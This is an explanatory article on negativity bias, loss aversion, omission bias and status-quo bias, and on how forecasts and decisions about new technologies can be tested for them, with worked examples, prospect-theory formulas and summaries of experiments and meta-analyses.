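# Negativity bias and status-quo bias in forecasting and in decisions about new technologies

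## What the two biases are and how a judgement is shown to be biased

Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad outcomes or bad news more weight than good ones of equal size. Status-quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is the existing one. Psychologists and economists have documented both, largely in experiments where people trade small goods, choose between investments or judge the characters in a short story. Both biases matter for new technologies because adopting one usually brings some new danger, while turning it down leaves everything as it is. A person with both biases will lean towards refusal whether or not the technology does more harm than good. But refusal and gloomy forecasts can also be correct, so an observer needs something to compare them with before calling either biased.

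### Four related tendencies

Rozin and Royzman claim in *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* that bad events outweigh good ones in most situations, for animals as well as people. For example, a cockroach makes a good meal inedible by touching it, but no food is good enough to make a plate of cockroaches appetising by touching them. Rozin and Royzman concede exceptions, such as people using positive words more often than negative ones. The psychologist Guido Peeters and his colleagues reconciled the two patterns by pointing out that good events are much more common than bad ones, so it is useful to expect good events and watch for bad ones. Rozin and Royzman also admit a problem of measurement, since good and bad events can be called equal in size only if they share a scale. A $100 loss can be compared directly with a $100 win, but a reactor accident can be compared with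 a year of cheap electricity only after somebody converts both into lives or money.

Loss aversion is the form of negativity bias in which a loss from a reference point counts for more than an equal gain. The reference point is what a person compares outcomes with, usually what they have now. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an economist who bought Bordeaux at $10 a bottle and could now sell each bottle for $200 at auction. The economist occasionally drinks a bottle but would neither buy nor sell one at that price. The loss-aversion coefficient, λ (lambda), is the weight a person gives a loss divided by the weight they give an equal gain. A λ of 1 means no loss aversion, and Kahneman and colleagues estimate λ at about 2 for small and moderate sums of money.

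Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave status-quo bias its name. A colleague of theirs ate the same ham and cheese sandwich at lunch for 26 years, ordered chicken salad one day in 1968, and ate chicken salad on every working day after that. Loss aversion would produce such behaviour, since the drawbacks of a change look like losses and its advantages like gains. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in questions whose wording contained no gains or losses, so loss aversion is probably not its only cause. (The colleague may also simply have liked chicken salad. An anecdote cannot rule that out.)

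Omission bias is judging harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked students about John, a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill and knows that the opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the club's house dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it, and in both endings the opponent falls ill. Subjects often rated the harmful omission in such stories as less immoral than the harmful act. The preregistered replication *Omission bias*, with 313 participants, reproduced the result.

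Spranca and colleagues grant that the distinction between harmful acts and omissions usually makes sense, because people who fail to act often don't know about the harm, and acting usually takes more effort and so a firmer intention. They object that people also apply the distinction when knowledge, intention and outcome are the same. They define a bias as a way of thinking that keeps people from reaching their own goals, including altruistic ones, so someone can have a bias and still deny it after careful reflection. Philosophers who hold that certain harmful acts are in themselves worse than the matching omissions would not accept that applying the distinction in these cases is an error.

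Keeping the existing option usually takes no action, so status-quo bias and omission bias are hard to tell apart. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission bias*, separated them with stories in which a person had to act to keep things as they were. Henry objects when his investment manager proposes switching his shares, so he keeps them and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had agreed. Frank lets such a switch happen and ends up $1,200 worse off than if he had objected. Subjects expected Henry, who had acted to prevent a change, to feel worse than Frank. In another experiment, which tested choices, subjects favoured inaction but showed no consistent preference for the status quo. Ritov and Baron concluded that at least part of what others had measured as status-quo bias was omission bias.

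### Misjudging a danger and overweighting it

Someone who turns down a technology because of a harm it might do may overestimate the probability of that harm. Or they may estimate the probability correctly but give the harm more weight than its probability and size warrant. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell which error led to it.

Barberis, in *The Psychology of Tail Events*, an article on how people think about rare and extreme events, treats the judgement of probability and the weighting as two steps, a belief followed by a preference. An event with a true probability of 0.001 may seem to a person to have a probability of 0.002, and the person may then weight it in the decision as though the figure were higher still. For Barberis overestimation is a mistake, while it is less clear that overweighting is one. A person who pays $5 to avoid a 0.001 chance of losing $5,000 may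 know the odds perfectly and simply dislike large losses. Nor does misjudgement always run towards gloom: before 2008 most people appear to have thought a severe financial crisis highly improbable. (Whether people judge an outcome more probable because it is worse, the severity effect, is a further question.)

In a numerical example, an existing danger gives each person a 3% chance of a harm of 1,000 units, an expected harm of 30. A technology removes that danger but brings its own 2% chance of the same harm, an expected harm of 20. Adopting it reduces expected harm by 10 units per person, so anyone who wants less harm should accept it. Someone could still refuse it, either because they falsely believe its risk is higher or because they give the harm it causes a heavier weight than the harm it prevents.

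Suppose a person with loss aversion of λ = 2 compares both options with life as it is today. Removing the old danger is a gain of 30. The new danger is a loss and counts double, 2 × 20 = 40, so the person refuses the technology. If the same person instead compares both options with a life free of either danger, the old danger is also a loss. It counts as 2 × 30 = 60, against 40 for the new one, so the person accepts, although no fact about the technology has changed. A second person has no loss aversion but believes that the technology's risk is 4%. For this person the new danger comes to 40, against 30 for the old one, so this person also refuses.

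| How the person sees the choice | Weight against keeping the old danger | Weight against the technology | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities, λ = 1 | 30 | 20 | accept |
| λ = 2, old danger's removal a gain, new danger a loss | 30 | 40 | refuse |
| λ = 2, both dangers losses | 60 | 40 | accept |
| λ = 1, the 2% misjudged as 4% | 30 | 40 | refuse |

More generally, a person who takes today as the reference point refuses whenever λ times the new risk, as they judge it, exceeds the old risk. With λ = 2, they would accept only if the technology brought the risk below 1.5%, half its present level. Small errors can also combine to cause a refusal. Someone with λ = 1.3 who puts the new risk at 2.5% refuses, because 1.3 × 2.5% is 3.25%, which exceeds the present 3%. With either error alone, they would have accepted.

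The remedy depends on the error. Good evidence that the true risk is 2% should change the mind of the person who believed it was 4%, but not of the loss-averse person, who already knew the figure. Reminding the loss-averse person that the old danger is also a harm might work better. Choices alone do not show which error a person is making, because the same choices can fit many combinations of preferences and expectations. Manski (2004) raised this problem for economics generally in *Measuring Expectations* and advised asking people for their probabilities directly.

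### Testing a probability against events

A single probability forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong. If a forecaster gives a harm a 2% chance and it happens, the 2% may still have been right. Testing for bias therefore takes a set of forecasts. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a body of meteorologists, explains in its guide to methods how to group forecasts by their stated probability and compare that probability with how often the events happened. Forecasts are calibrated when the two agree, so that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. For forecasts of bad events, pessimism can be measured more simply, as the average probability forecasters gave minus the share of the events that happened. If they gave 50% on average and 30% happened, their pessimism was 20 percentage points.

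The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives two events probabilities of 80% and 40%, and only the first happens. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16, so the score is their average, 0.10. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

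Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau so that forecasters would gain nothing by stating a probability they didn't believe. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50% and 0.30 by saying 0%. Brier's example was a set of ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale (Brier's ran from 0 to 2). Forecasting the base rate every time, which was the 30% frequency of rain over the whole set, would have scored 0.21.

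Brier also checked the calibration of a longer series of 85 forecasts. When the forecaster had given rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, and Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust the scale. Using the errors in old forecasts to correct new ones is called recalibration.

A low Brier score does not prove skill, because a forecaster can score well on rare events by saying they will not happen. Meteorologists therefore compare forecasters' scores with those of forecasts that take no skill, such as the base rate or the prediction that nothing will change, which they call persistence. Persistence can be hard to beat in fields where little changes from year to year. The comparison with persistence also helps prevent unfounded claims of status-quo bias, because a forecaster who expects things to stay as they are has made an error only if change comes more often than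 the forecaster allowed for.

Judgements about rare harms are hard to test this way. In the worked example, one person estimated a 2% risk at 4%. If 100 people each face a 2% risk, there is about a one in seven chance that four or more of them will be harmed, and the expected Brier scores of the two estimates differ by only 0.0004. Telling the estimates apart takes many hundreds of cases or more, and a new technology rarely has that many when people must decide about it.

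### Testing a weight against another version of the choice

No event can show that a person gives a loss too much weight, so researchers present the same choice with two different reference points and check whether the answers differ. Kahneman and colleagues did this with coffee mugs and 77 students at Simon Fraser University. One group, the sellers, received a mug and stated at which prices they would sell it. The other group, the choosers, had no mug and stated at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Both groups were therefore choosing between a mug and cash, but the median price was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. Because the students were randomly assigned to groups, a difference in taste for mugs is unlikely to explain the gap. Misjudged probabilities can't explain it either, since the choice didn't involve any.

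Samuelson and Zeckhauser used the same principle. Some of their subjects read that they had inherited money and had four investments to choose from. Others read that they had inherited a portfolio with a significant part already in one of the four, and that the tax and commission on any change would be insignificant. If more people choose an option when they already hold it, its status as the existing option must be the cause. But some of their other questions gave little information about the options, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser recognized that subjects might favour the existing one because they assumed somebody had picked it for a good reason.

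Such a test shows that two answers are inconsistent, but it cannot by itself show which is better. The worked example has an outside standard, the count of expected harm, and the person who treats both dangers as losses agrees with it. No such standard exists for the value of the mug, so $7.12 is no more obviously wrong than $3.12.

### When it is rational to prefer the familiar

The cost of switching can exceed the benefit. Samuelson and Zeckhauser cite the typewriter keyboard and American use of nonmetric measures, which persist because replacing them would be so expensive. In the worked example, switching to the technology would not be worthwhile if it cost 11 units per person, because it saves only 10.

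People also know more about what they have. A family that returns to the same holiday spot every year may be missing a better one, but it knows this one is reliable, and studying the alternatives would take time. With technologies, the 3% for the existing one may rest on decades of records and the 2% for the new one on a few trials. Thinner evidence is not in itself a reason to refuse the new technology, because if 2% is really the best estimate, the true figure is as likely to be lower as higher. It becomes a reason if the people who made the estimate had a motive to keep it low, or if more evidence is on its way and the decision is hard to undo.

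Economists have a more exact argument about irreversible decisions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Suppose the 2% yearly risk is the average of two equally likely possibilities, zero and 4%, and one year of study will show which is correct. Suppose also that the choice covers ten years and nobody can withdraw the technology once it is adopted. Adopting it now means an expected harm of 20 a year, or 200 in total. Waiting means a harm of 30 from the old danger in the first year. After that, people adopt the technology if the study finds no risk, and otherwise keep the old danger at 30 a year, so the expected total is 30 + 9 × 15 = 165. Waiting is better, even though adopting now is better than never adopting, which means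 a harm of 300. The argument fails if nobody learns anything during the delay. It also fails if people can withdraw the technology once they learn that it is dangerous, because then the expected harm is lower if they start at once.

The last argument starts from the fact that missing a danger often costs far more than a false alarm. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses it to explain why anxiety, pain and cough so often seem excessive. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, work it out for an animal that sees something in the grass which may be a snake or a stick. Sticks are nine times as common as snakes. Moving away needlessly costs 1 unit, and staying beside a snake costs up to 50. The animal should compare how likely this sight would be if the thing were a snake with how likely it would be if it were a stick, and move whenever the ratio exceeds

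(chance of a stick ÷ chance of a snake) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

If a miss does 50 units of harm, the threshold is 9 × 1/50 = 0.18, so the animal should move even when the sight is five times as typical of a stick as of a snake. If snakes were rare and nearly harmless, the same rule would require strong evidence before the animal moved. Where a missed opportunity is worse than a failed attempt, the rule favours optimism.

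The animal need not believe there is a snake. At that threshold the chance of one is only about 2%, and an animal that knew this exactly would still do best to move. Haselton and Nettle count behaving as if something were true as believing it. McKay and Efferson separate biased behaviour from biased belief, and argue that a difference in harm between the two kinds of error favours false beliefs only if we also assume that the mind is limited in its ability to form accurate ones. In published forecasts, biased behaviour and biased belief can be hard to tell apart. The WWRP/WGNE guide says forecasters may be justified in deliberately overforecasting a rare event such as fog at an airport, where a miss is expensive. Such a forecaster would look pessimistic in a calibration test without holding any false belief.

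The argument for giving extra weight to a new technology's harms holds only if a false alarm does little harm. In the worked example, refusing the technology leaves the 3% danger in place, which adds 10 units of expected harm per person. The argument also requires that the harm of a miss has not already been counted. The 1,000 units already measure that harm, so doubling them out of caution counts it twice. If the new harm is worse than the old one, say 1,600 units, the calculation should use 1,600. The expected harm is then 32 units with the technology and 30 without it, so refusing it is correct.

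## How much more losses weigh than gains

In the worked example, a person with a λ of 2 turned down the less dangerous technology. With a λ of 1.5 they would have been indifferent, and with a lower one they would have accepted it, so a decision can depend on the size of λ. Psychologists and economists have estimated λ hundreds of times since 1992, and averages of those estimates range from about 1.3 to about 2. Most of this work concerns money, but loss aversion also became a leading piece of evidence for the much broader claim that bad things in general affect people more than good ones.

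### The claim that bad is stronger than good

In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good* (2001), Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues made the broadest version of the claim, that bad things have larger, more consistent, more varied or longer-lasting effects than good things of the same type. They drew evidence from across psychology. A study of a dormitory for married students had found that people befriend their neighbours, but a later study found that living close together predicts enmity even better than friendship. In another study, people who had a bad day also felt worse the day after, while a good day had no noticeable effect on the next. Baumeister and colleagues think evolution produced this pattern because an animal that ignores a real snake in the grass risks more than one that moves away needlessly.

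Because the topic was too broad for a keyword search, Baumeister and colleagues wrote to the email list of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, received about 100 replies, and used those as starting points. A collection made this way can show that an effect occurs in many areas, but it is worse at showing how often the effect is absent. They did look for counterexamples and found hardly any, and one of them said in a later interview (BPS, *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things*) that none had appeared since. Some of the comparisons are also uneven. About a year after the event, people paralysed in accidents were less happy than a control group, while lottery winners were no happier than the control group. Baumeister and colleagues admit that nobody can show that winning a lottery is as big an event as paralysis.

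In a review published the same year, Rozin and Royzman divided negativity bias into four parts. Negative potency is negativity bias in the narrow sense used so far. In American presidential elections, for instance, the governing party loses votes after an economic downturn but gains almost none after an upturn. Steeper negative gradients means that as events approach, bad ones get worse faster than good ones get better. Dread of an operation might grow faster in the last week than excitement about a holiday. Rozin and Royzman call the evidence for this minimal, and the clearest of it comes from animals.

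Negativity dominance means that a combination of good and bad events feels worse than the separate feelings would predict. For example, if losing $100 feels as bad to someone as winning $150 feels good, the two feelings should cancel out when both happen, but under negativity dominance the person would feel worse off. Greater negative differentiation means that people make finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones, and have more words for the bad ones.

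Only potency corresponds to λ. Rozin and Royzman consider dominance the most robust of the four forms of negativity bias. Because a technology has both good and bad effects, dominance could affect how people receive it even if their λ is 1. Rozin and Royzman were less sure of loss aversion than later writers who cite them, and in their unpublished data, plain gains and losses of money did not reliably show it.

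### Prospect theory's formulas

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles, in 1979. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it the form that most researchers now use. Each outcome x, counted from the reference point, has a value v(x):

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss.

The exponents α and β are usually below 1, so a second $100 matters less than the first. The coefficient λ multiplies every loss. Each probability p also gets a decision weight w(p):

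w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

For losses, the exponent is δ instead of γ. An exponent of 1 would make the weight equal to the probability, but an exponent somewhat below 1 makes the weight higher than the probability when the probability is small and lower when it is large. To value a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its weight and adds the results. If the sum is above zero, the person prefers the gamble to leaving things as they are.

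Tversky and Kahneman estimated the numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, with its average payoff and seven sure amounts. The student chose between the gamble and each sure amount, then did the same with a more closely spaced set of amounts to narrow down the sum at which they switched. Fifty-six of the gambles involved either gains or losses but not both, so eight further problems dealt with loss aversion. In four of these, students saw a coin toss with a fixed loss and indicated how large the gain had to be for them to accept the toss.

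| Possible loss | Median gain the students required | Gain ÷ loss |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $61 | 2.44 |
| $50 | $101 | 2.02 |
| $100 | $202 | 2.02 |
| $150 | $280 | 1.87 |

In another problem both sides of the coin paid money. When the smaller prize fell from $50 to $20, the students wanted the larger one to rise from $120 to $149, about a dollar more for each dollar taken off the smaller prize. They asked for double compensation only when the change could leave them with a loss. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student separately and obtained median values of 2.25 for λ, 0.88 for both α and β, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. The gambles were hypothetical, and each student received $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman defended the hypothetical gambles by saying that, in their experience, paying people by results made little difference.

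### A coin toss and a small chance of loss

Suppose a coin toss wins $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails, for an average gain of $25. With the 1992 figures, the gain has a value of 150^0.88 = 82.2 and the loss a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5. A 50% chance gets a weight of 0.421 for gains and 0.454 for losses. The gamble is worth 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −24.2, so a person with these preferences refuses it.

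The formulas imply that the person would want a gain of about $274 before accepting, but the median student wanted only $202. The estimates thus exaggerate the students' caution in this problem. The value of λ also depends on the formula used to calculate it. If values equal dollar amounts and weights equal probabilities, an answer of $202 gives a λ of 2.02. With the curved values and weights above, it gives 1.72.

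It is hard to say whether refusing a single toss is an error, because a person may simply dislike losing $100. A policy of refusing every such toss is easier to criticise. Someone who played 100 times would win $2,500 on average and have less than a 2% chance of losing money overall. A person who refuses each toss as it comes gives that up, and would probably regret it on seeing the total.

The weighting function produces a different kind of caution. A 5% chance of losing $100 is an average loss of $5, but the formula gives 5% a weight of about 11% and predicts that people will pay about $8 to be rid of the risk. The median student's answer was $8. λ doesn't affect this prediction, because the fee and the risk are both losses and λ multiplies them equally.

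Someone who wrongly believed that the chance was 8%, and who took money and probabilities at face value, would also pay $8. But the students knew the true probability and the average loss, because the computer displayed them. If told that the chance was 5%, the mistaken person would pay only $5, while the students would still pay $8. Someone who both believed the chance was 8% and overweighted it would pay more than $11.

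People overweight small chances of good outcomes as well as bad ones, so overweighting is not a form of negativity bias either. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, nearly three times its average payoff and more than they would have paid to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100. If small chances of harm put people off a technology, small chances of a great benefit should attract them to it.

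### When loss aversion disappears

Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, concluded that the evidence does not show that losses have more impact than gains on balance, and that loss aversion occurs only in certain settings. One of their arguments, which Collins (2019) reviews in *The case against loss aversion*, is that in many experiments subjects can refuse a bet by doing nothing. A refusal may then come from reluctance to act, which is also one explanation of why people keep what they have. When researchers asked people to choose between $0 for certain and an even chance of winning or losing $10, so that either option required an active choice, little loss aversion remained unless the stakes were large.

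Gal and Rucker also let people divide money between a sure return of 3% and a risky bet that would break even on average. About 80% put something into the bet, which a loss-averse person should never do. But people asked to divide money often put a little into every option, so this is weaker evidence against loss aversion than it looks.

Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* describes six experiments in which the psychologists Eyal Ert and Ido Erev reached a similar conclusion. They found that loss aversion tends to appear when the safe option is the status quo, when the sums are large, when other bets on the list make a bet look bad by contrast, and when people work through a long series of bets without feedback. The effect vanished when they removed these features. This is the closest this literature comes to a tested remedy, and it suggests that asking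 people to choose between two named options, and letting them see results, might reduce loss aversion where the stakes are small.

Eldad Yechiam and Guy Hochman surveyed experiments with even bets. When researchers told people the odds, people showed loss aversion mostly for hypothetical sums in the hundreds of dollars, and often not for small ones. Collins objects that prospect theory puts the kink in the value curve at zero, so an effect that needs large stakes is different from the one in the theory. The 1992 figures do not show this divide, since the students demanded the highest ratio of gain to loss, 2.44, at the smallest loss, $25. But that loss was hypothetical, and they may have treated it casually. Later experiments did find loss aversion for small sums, though critics attribute this to the methods.

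Yechiam and Hochman also found no loss aversion when people learned the odds by trying the options repeatedly. In a 2026 talk abstract, *What Drives Loss Aversion Across Learning Contexts in Risky Choice*, Busch and Pachur describe a reanalysis of all the data sets that allow a direct comparison of described and experienced odds, with more than 430 people in each condition. Contradicting Yechiam and Hochman, an earlier poster on the reanalysis (Busch, 2024) reported that people gave losses extra weight in most of the data sets, whether the odds were described to them or learned by experience.

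Estimates of loss aversion also depend on the range of bets. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart gave people lists of coin tosses and changed how large the gains and losses on the list could be. *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains* recounts that they could make the estimated loss aversion disappear or even reverse. If losses on a list run up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $20 loss is the worst on the list and a $20 gain is middling. Most experimenters use lists like that, with gains larger than losses, because they expect people to be loss averse. Other researchers objected that lists with different ranges contain different bets, so the estimates are not comparable. In reply, Walasek and Stewart's side defended the finding that the range affects people's choices but agreed that λ, estimated this way, is not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

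In *Absolute and relative stability of loss aversion across contexts*, Kellen, Klauer and colleagues tested the same people with different sets of bets. Changing the bets shifted people's loss aversion, though somewhat inconsistently, but those who were more loss averse than others with one set tended to be so with the next. It therefore makes more sense to call one person more loss averse than another than to give either of them a single λ for all occasions. In laboratory samples, roughly a quarter of people have a λ below 1, meaning they weigh gains more heavily than losses.

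Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, argue that people may compare outcomes with a reference point other than the status quo, and with more than one at once. Someone in the worked example who compared the technology both with life today and with life free of either danger would feel inclined both to accept it and to reject it, and no single λ would describe them.

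### Why two averages of λ disagree

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, estimated an average λ of 1.31. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, estimated 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The difference changes the decision in the worked example. The person weighs the old danger at 30, so they accept the technology if λ is 1.31, which gives the new danger a weight of 26, but refuse it if λ is 1.955, which raises that weight to 39.

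Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments with bets that mixed gains and losses, and only those for which they could get the raw data. That left 19 estimates from 17 articles. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), whose working paper preceded the 2024 article, accepted any empirical estimate of λ. Their search returned 1,547 papers, and after adding unpublished work they had 607 estimates from 150 papers. About half of the studies were laboratory experiments, and the rest included field experiments, surveys, and studies of share prices and television game shows.

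They also treated the evidence differently. Walasek and colleagues fitted one version of prospect theory to all the raw choices, while Brown and colleagues used the estimates that the original researchers had reported, whatever formula they had used. The $202 answer shows how much a formula can matter in a single case, but across Brown and colleagues' studies the choice of formula for the value of money made little difference, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

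Whether researchers report the mean or the median matters more. In the 85 cases where the original researchers reported both for their subjects' λ, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few extremely loss-averse people raise the mean much more than the median. Selective publication may also raise the figure. Brown and colleagues estimated that λ was about 0.27 lower in unpublished papers, though a difference of that size could be chance. They argue against a larger distortion, with decent but indirect evidence. The features they recorded, such as the type of subject or reward, together explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates.

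A λ of about 1.7 for a typical person fits most of this evidence. It is the median of the estimates Brown and colleagues collected, and roughly their figure for unpublished work. An earlier meta-analysis they cite, on how consumers choose between brands, gave 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model. Almost 94% of the estimates Brown and colleagues collected exceeded 1, so the claim that loss aversion does not exist looks wrong, at least for the sort of choices researchers usually study. With a λ of 1.7, the person in the worked example still refuses the technology, but the losses outweigh the gains by only 34 to 30, so a slightly safer technology would win them over.

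Kai Ruggeri and colleagues defended prospect theory in a different way in 2020, by putting the questions from the 1979 paper to about 4,000 people in 19 countries. Most of the original patterns reappeared, often in a weaker form. This is good evidence for the theory as a whole, including the way people reverse their attitude to risk when gains become losses, but it provides little information about λ. As Brown and colleagues point out, only a choice that mixes gains and losses can reveal loss aversion, and the 1979 questions offered gains or losses separately. Yechiam has argued that the 1979 paper had little evidence for loss aversion. Collins examines this argument in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption* but does not fully accept the critics' stronger statements.

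### Whether bad things are potent because they are rare

The experiments with lists of bets suggest that how strongly a loss affects people depends on what else they have seen. A rival account of negativity bias rests on a similar idea. Peeters and his colleagues pointed out that bad events are less common than good ones, and that rare things stand out and stay in memory. Bad things are also more varied. For example, a healthy body temperature lies within a narrow range, while an unhealthy one can be too high or too low. On this account, people respond strongly to bad information because it is unusual, so unusual good information should have the same effect.

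*Negativity Bias*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, describes how L. M. Sperlich and Christian Unkelbach tested for the bias. They showed people neutral shapes paired with pleasant pictures, such as puppies, or unpleasant ones, such as spiders, and then measured how much people liked the shapes. Similar earlier experiments had used equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant pairings and had found no negativity bias. Sperlich and Unkelbach showed one group four shapes with pleasant pictures and one with an unpleasant picture. A second group saw four unpleasant pairings and one pleasant one.

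In the first group the single unpleasant picture had the stronger effect, and in the second the single pleasant picture did, so reversing which kind of picture was rare reversed the bias. That is a clear exception to the rule that Baumeister and colleagues proposed, though the experiments do not rule out some inborn advantage for bad things as well. Baumeister and colleagues had considered related explanations in 2001, including that bad information is more noticeable or tells people more, but answered that bad remained stronger in studies that controlled for these.

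If people react more strongly to bad information because it is rarer, their reaction may be good reasoning. Suppose that 10% of people are dishonest, and that an honest person returns a lost wallet 95% of the time and a dishonest one 50% of the time. If a stranger returns a wallet, a careful observer should lower the estimated chance that the stranger is dishonest from 10% to about 6%. If the stranger keeps it, the observer should raise the estimate to about 53%. Keeping the wallet is much stronger evidence because honest people seldom do it. An experimenter who saw only the size of the two reactions could easily mistake the difference for negativity bias.

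The same reasoning does not apply to the coin tosses, because a person who knows the odds learns no more from losing $100 than from winning it. Losses were also not rare in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, which included 28 gambles with only gains and 28 with only losses. Rarity could still matter if people bring habits to the gambles from a life in which losses are unusual. The experiments with shapes cannot test this, because they measured liking after a short session.

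## Why people stay with the option they already have

Loss aversion may help explain why people often stay with what they have, but researchers dispute how much it contributes. The cause matters because someone who dreads giving up the old option needs different help from someone who never gets round to deciding.

### The same choice with and without an existing option

Samuelson and Zeckhauser tested the tendency on 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. Their questionnaire described decisions with two, three or four options. In the neutral version of a question, all the options were new. In the other versions, one option was already in place, and that option differed from version to version. No student saw two versions of the same question, and nobody earned money from their answers.

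In the question about an inheritance, shares in a moderate-risk company had a 50% chance of rising by 30% in a year, a 20% chance of staying level and a 30% chance of falling by 20%. Shares in a high-risk company had a 40% chance of doubling, a 30% chance of staying level and a 30% chance of falling by 40%. Treasury bills would return a nearly certain 9%, and municipal bonds 6% tax-free.

| Investment | Share choosing it when they already held it | Share choosing it when they inherited only money | Share choosing it when they held another investment |
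|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk company | 39% (7 of 18) | 32% (9 of 28) | 29% (27 of 93) |
| High-risk company | 28% (8 of 29) | 18% (5 of 28) | 21% (17 of 82) |
| Treasury bills | 29% (13 of 45) | 18% (5 of 28) | 17% (11 of 66) |
| Municipal bonds | 47% (9 of 19) | 32% (9 of 28) | 21% (19 of 92) |

Each investment was most popular among the students who already held it. Of the 111 students who inherited a portfolio, 37 (33%) kept the investment it was in. About 23% would have done so if they had chosen at the same rates as the students who inherited money. The groups are small, and only the result for municipal bonds is clearly more than chance. The case for a bias rests on the whole questionnaire, where 31 of 54 comparisons passed a test that about five would pass by chance alone. The students may also not have thought very hard, since more of them chose the moderate-risk shares than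 the treasury bills, which are almost riskless and have the same average return of 9%.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised all the questions in two equations. If N is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, then

share when it is the existing option = 0.17 + 0.83 × N

share when another option is the existing one = 0.83 × N.

The results therefore look as if 17% of people keep whatever they have and the other 83% choose as they would in the neutral version. An option that half of people would pick in the neutral version gets about 59% when it is the existing option and 41% when its rival is. Unpopular options gain the most relative to their original support. For example, one with 9% support would rise to about 25%.

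In these questions, somebody else had chosen the existing option. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also asked students to run an airline and lease aircraft for two years, so that their first-year choice became the status quo in the second. In the clearest version, 62% leased a large fleet when the first year's forecast was bad. When a bad forecast followed a good one, 79% had a large fleet in the second year, although changing the lease was free. Two of the four versions showed no reliable effect, so the evidence that people stay with their own past choices is weaker. Afterwards, most of the students accepted that the group had shown a bias but doubted that they had shown it themselves.

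### Health plans and pension funds

People often stay with the option they have even when money is at stake, though it is harder to prove that this is a bias. In 1980, 62% of the Harvard University employees enrolled in a health plan had Blue Cross. By 1986 the university offered eight plans and Blue Cross had 30%. Only about 3% of employees changed plan in a typical year, and newcomers caused most of the shift. Among employees aged 32 to 41, 12% of those who had enrolled in 1985 or 1986 chose Blue Cross, against 33% of those who had enrolled before 1980. The gap was similar or wider at other ages. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculated that existing members would have had to switch about ten times as often to end up with the same plans as newcomers.

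Some of this loyalty was probably sensible, because leaving Blue Cross could mean leaving one's doctor. In 1985 Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that still let members choose their doctor, and 466 Blue Cross members moved to it within a year. That is more than the number of people who switched among all eight plans in either of the next two years.

The second set of data came from TIAA and CREF, the pension funds of American university teachers. Once a year, members could change how they divided new contributions between a fund of bonds and loans and a fund of shares, at no cost, but only 28% had ever done so. Yet new members divided their money much as existing ones did, so the data mostly show no bias by Samuelson and Zeckhauser's own test. Older people were the exception. Of those who joined at 60 or over, 38% put everything into the safer fund, against 33% of existing members of that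 age, who may have been keeping a plan they made when they were young. Only one member in three thought their original division had been an informed choice. Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested that the yearly statement could compare several divisions without marking the member's own, but they did not test this.

### What replicated

Three decades later, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, ran a preregistered repeat of four of the questions with American adults recruited online. A first sample of 311 people answered two of the questions, and a second sample of 316 answered all four a year later. The bias reappeared when people divided a road-safety budget, chose investments and chose between college jobs, but mostly did not when they chose the colour of a new car.

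Xiao and colleagues measured the effects partly as odds ratios, which divide the odds that people choose an option when it is the existing one by the odds that they choose it when another option is the existing one. A ratio of 3 would raise the share of people choosing an option from 25% to 50%. For the budget, every option had a ratio of at least 2.47 in the first sample and 2.78 in the second. The ratios ranged from 1.81 to 4.88 for the jobs and from 1.66 to 3.15 for the investments. These comparisons overstate the effect a little, because an option loses support when another is the existing one. Compared with the neutral version, the ratios for the investments were only 1.31 to 1.85.

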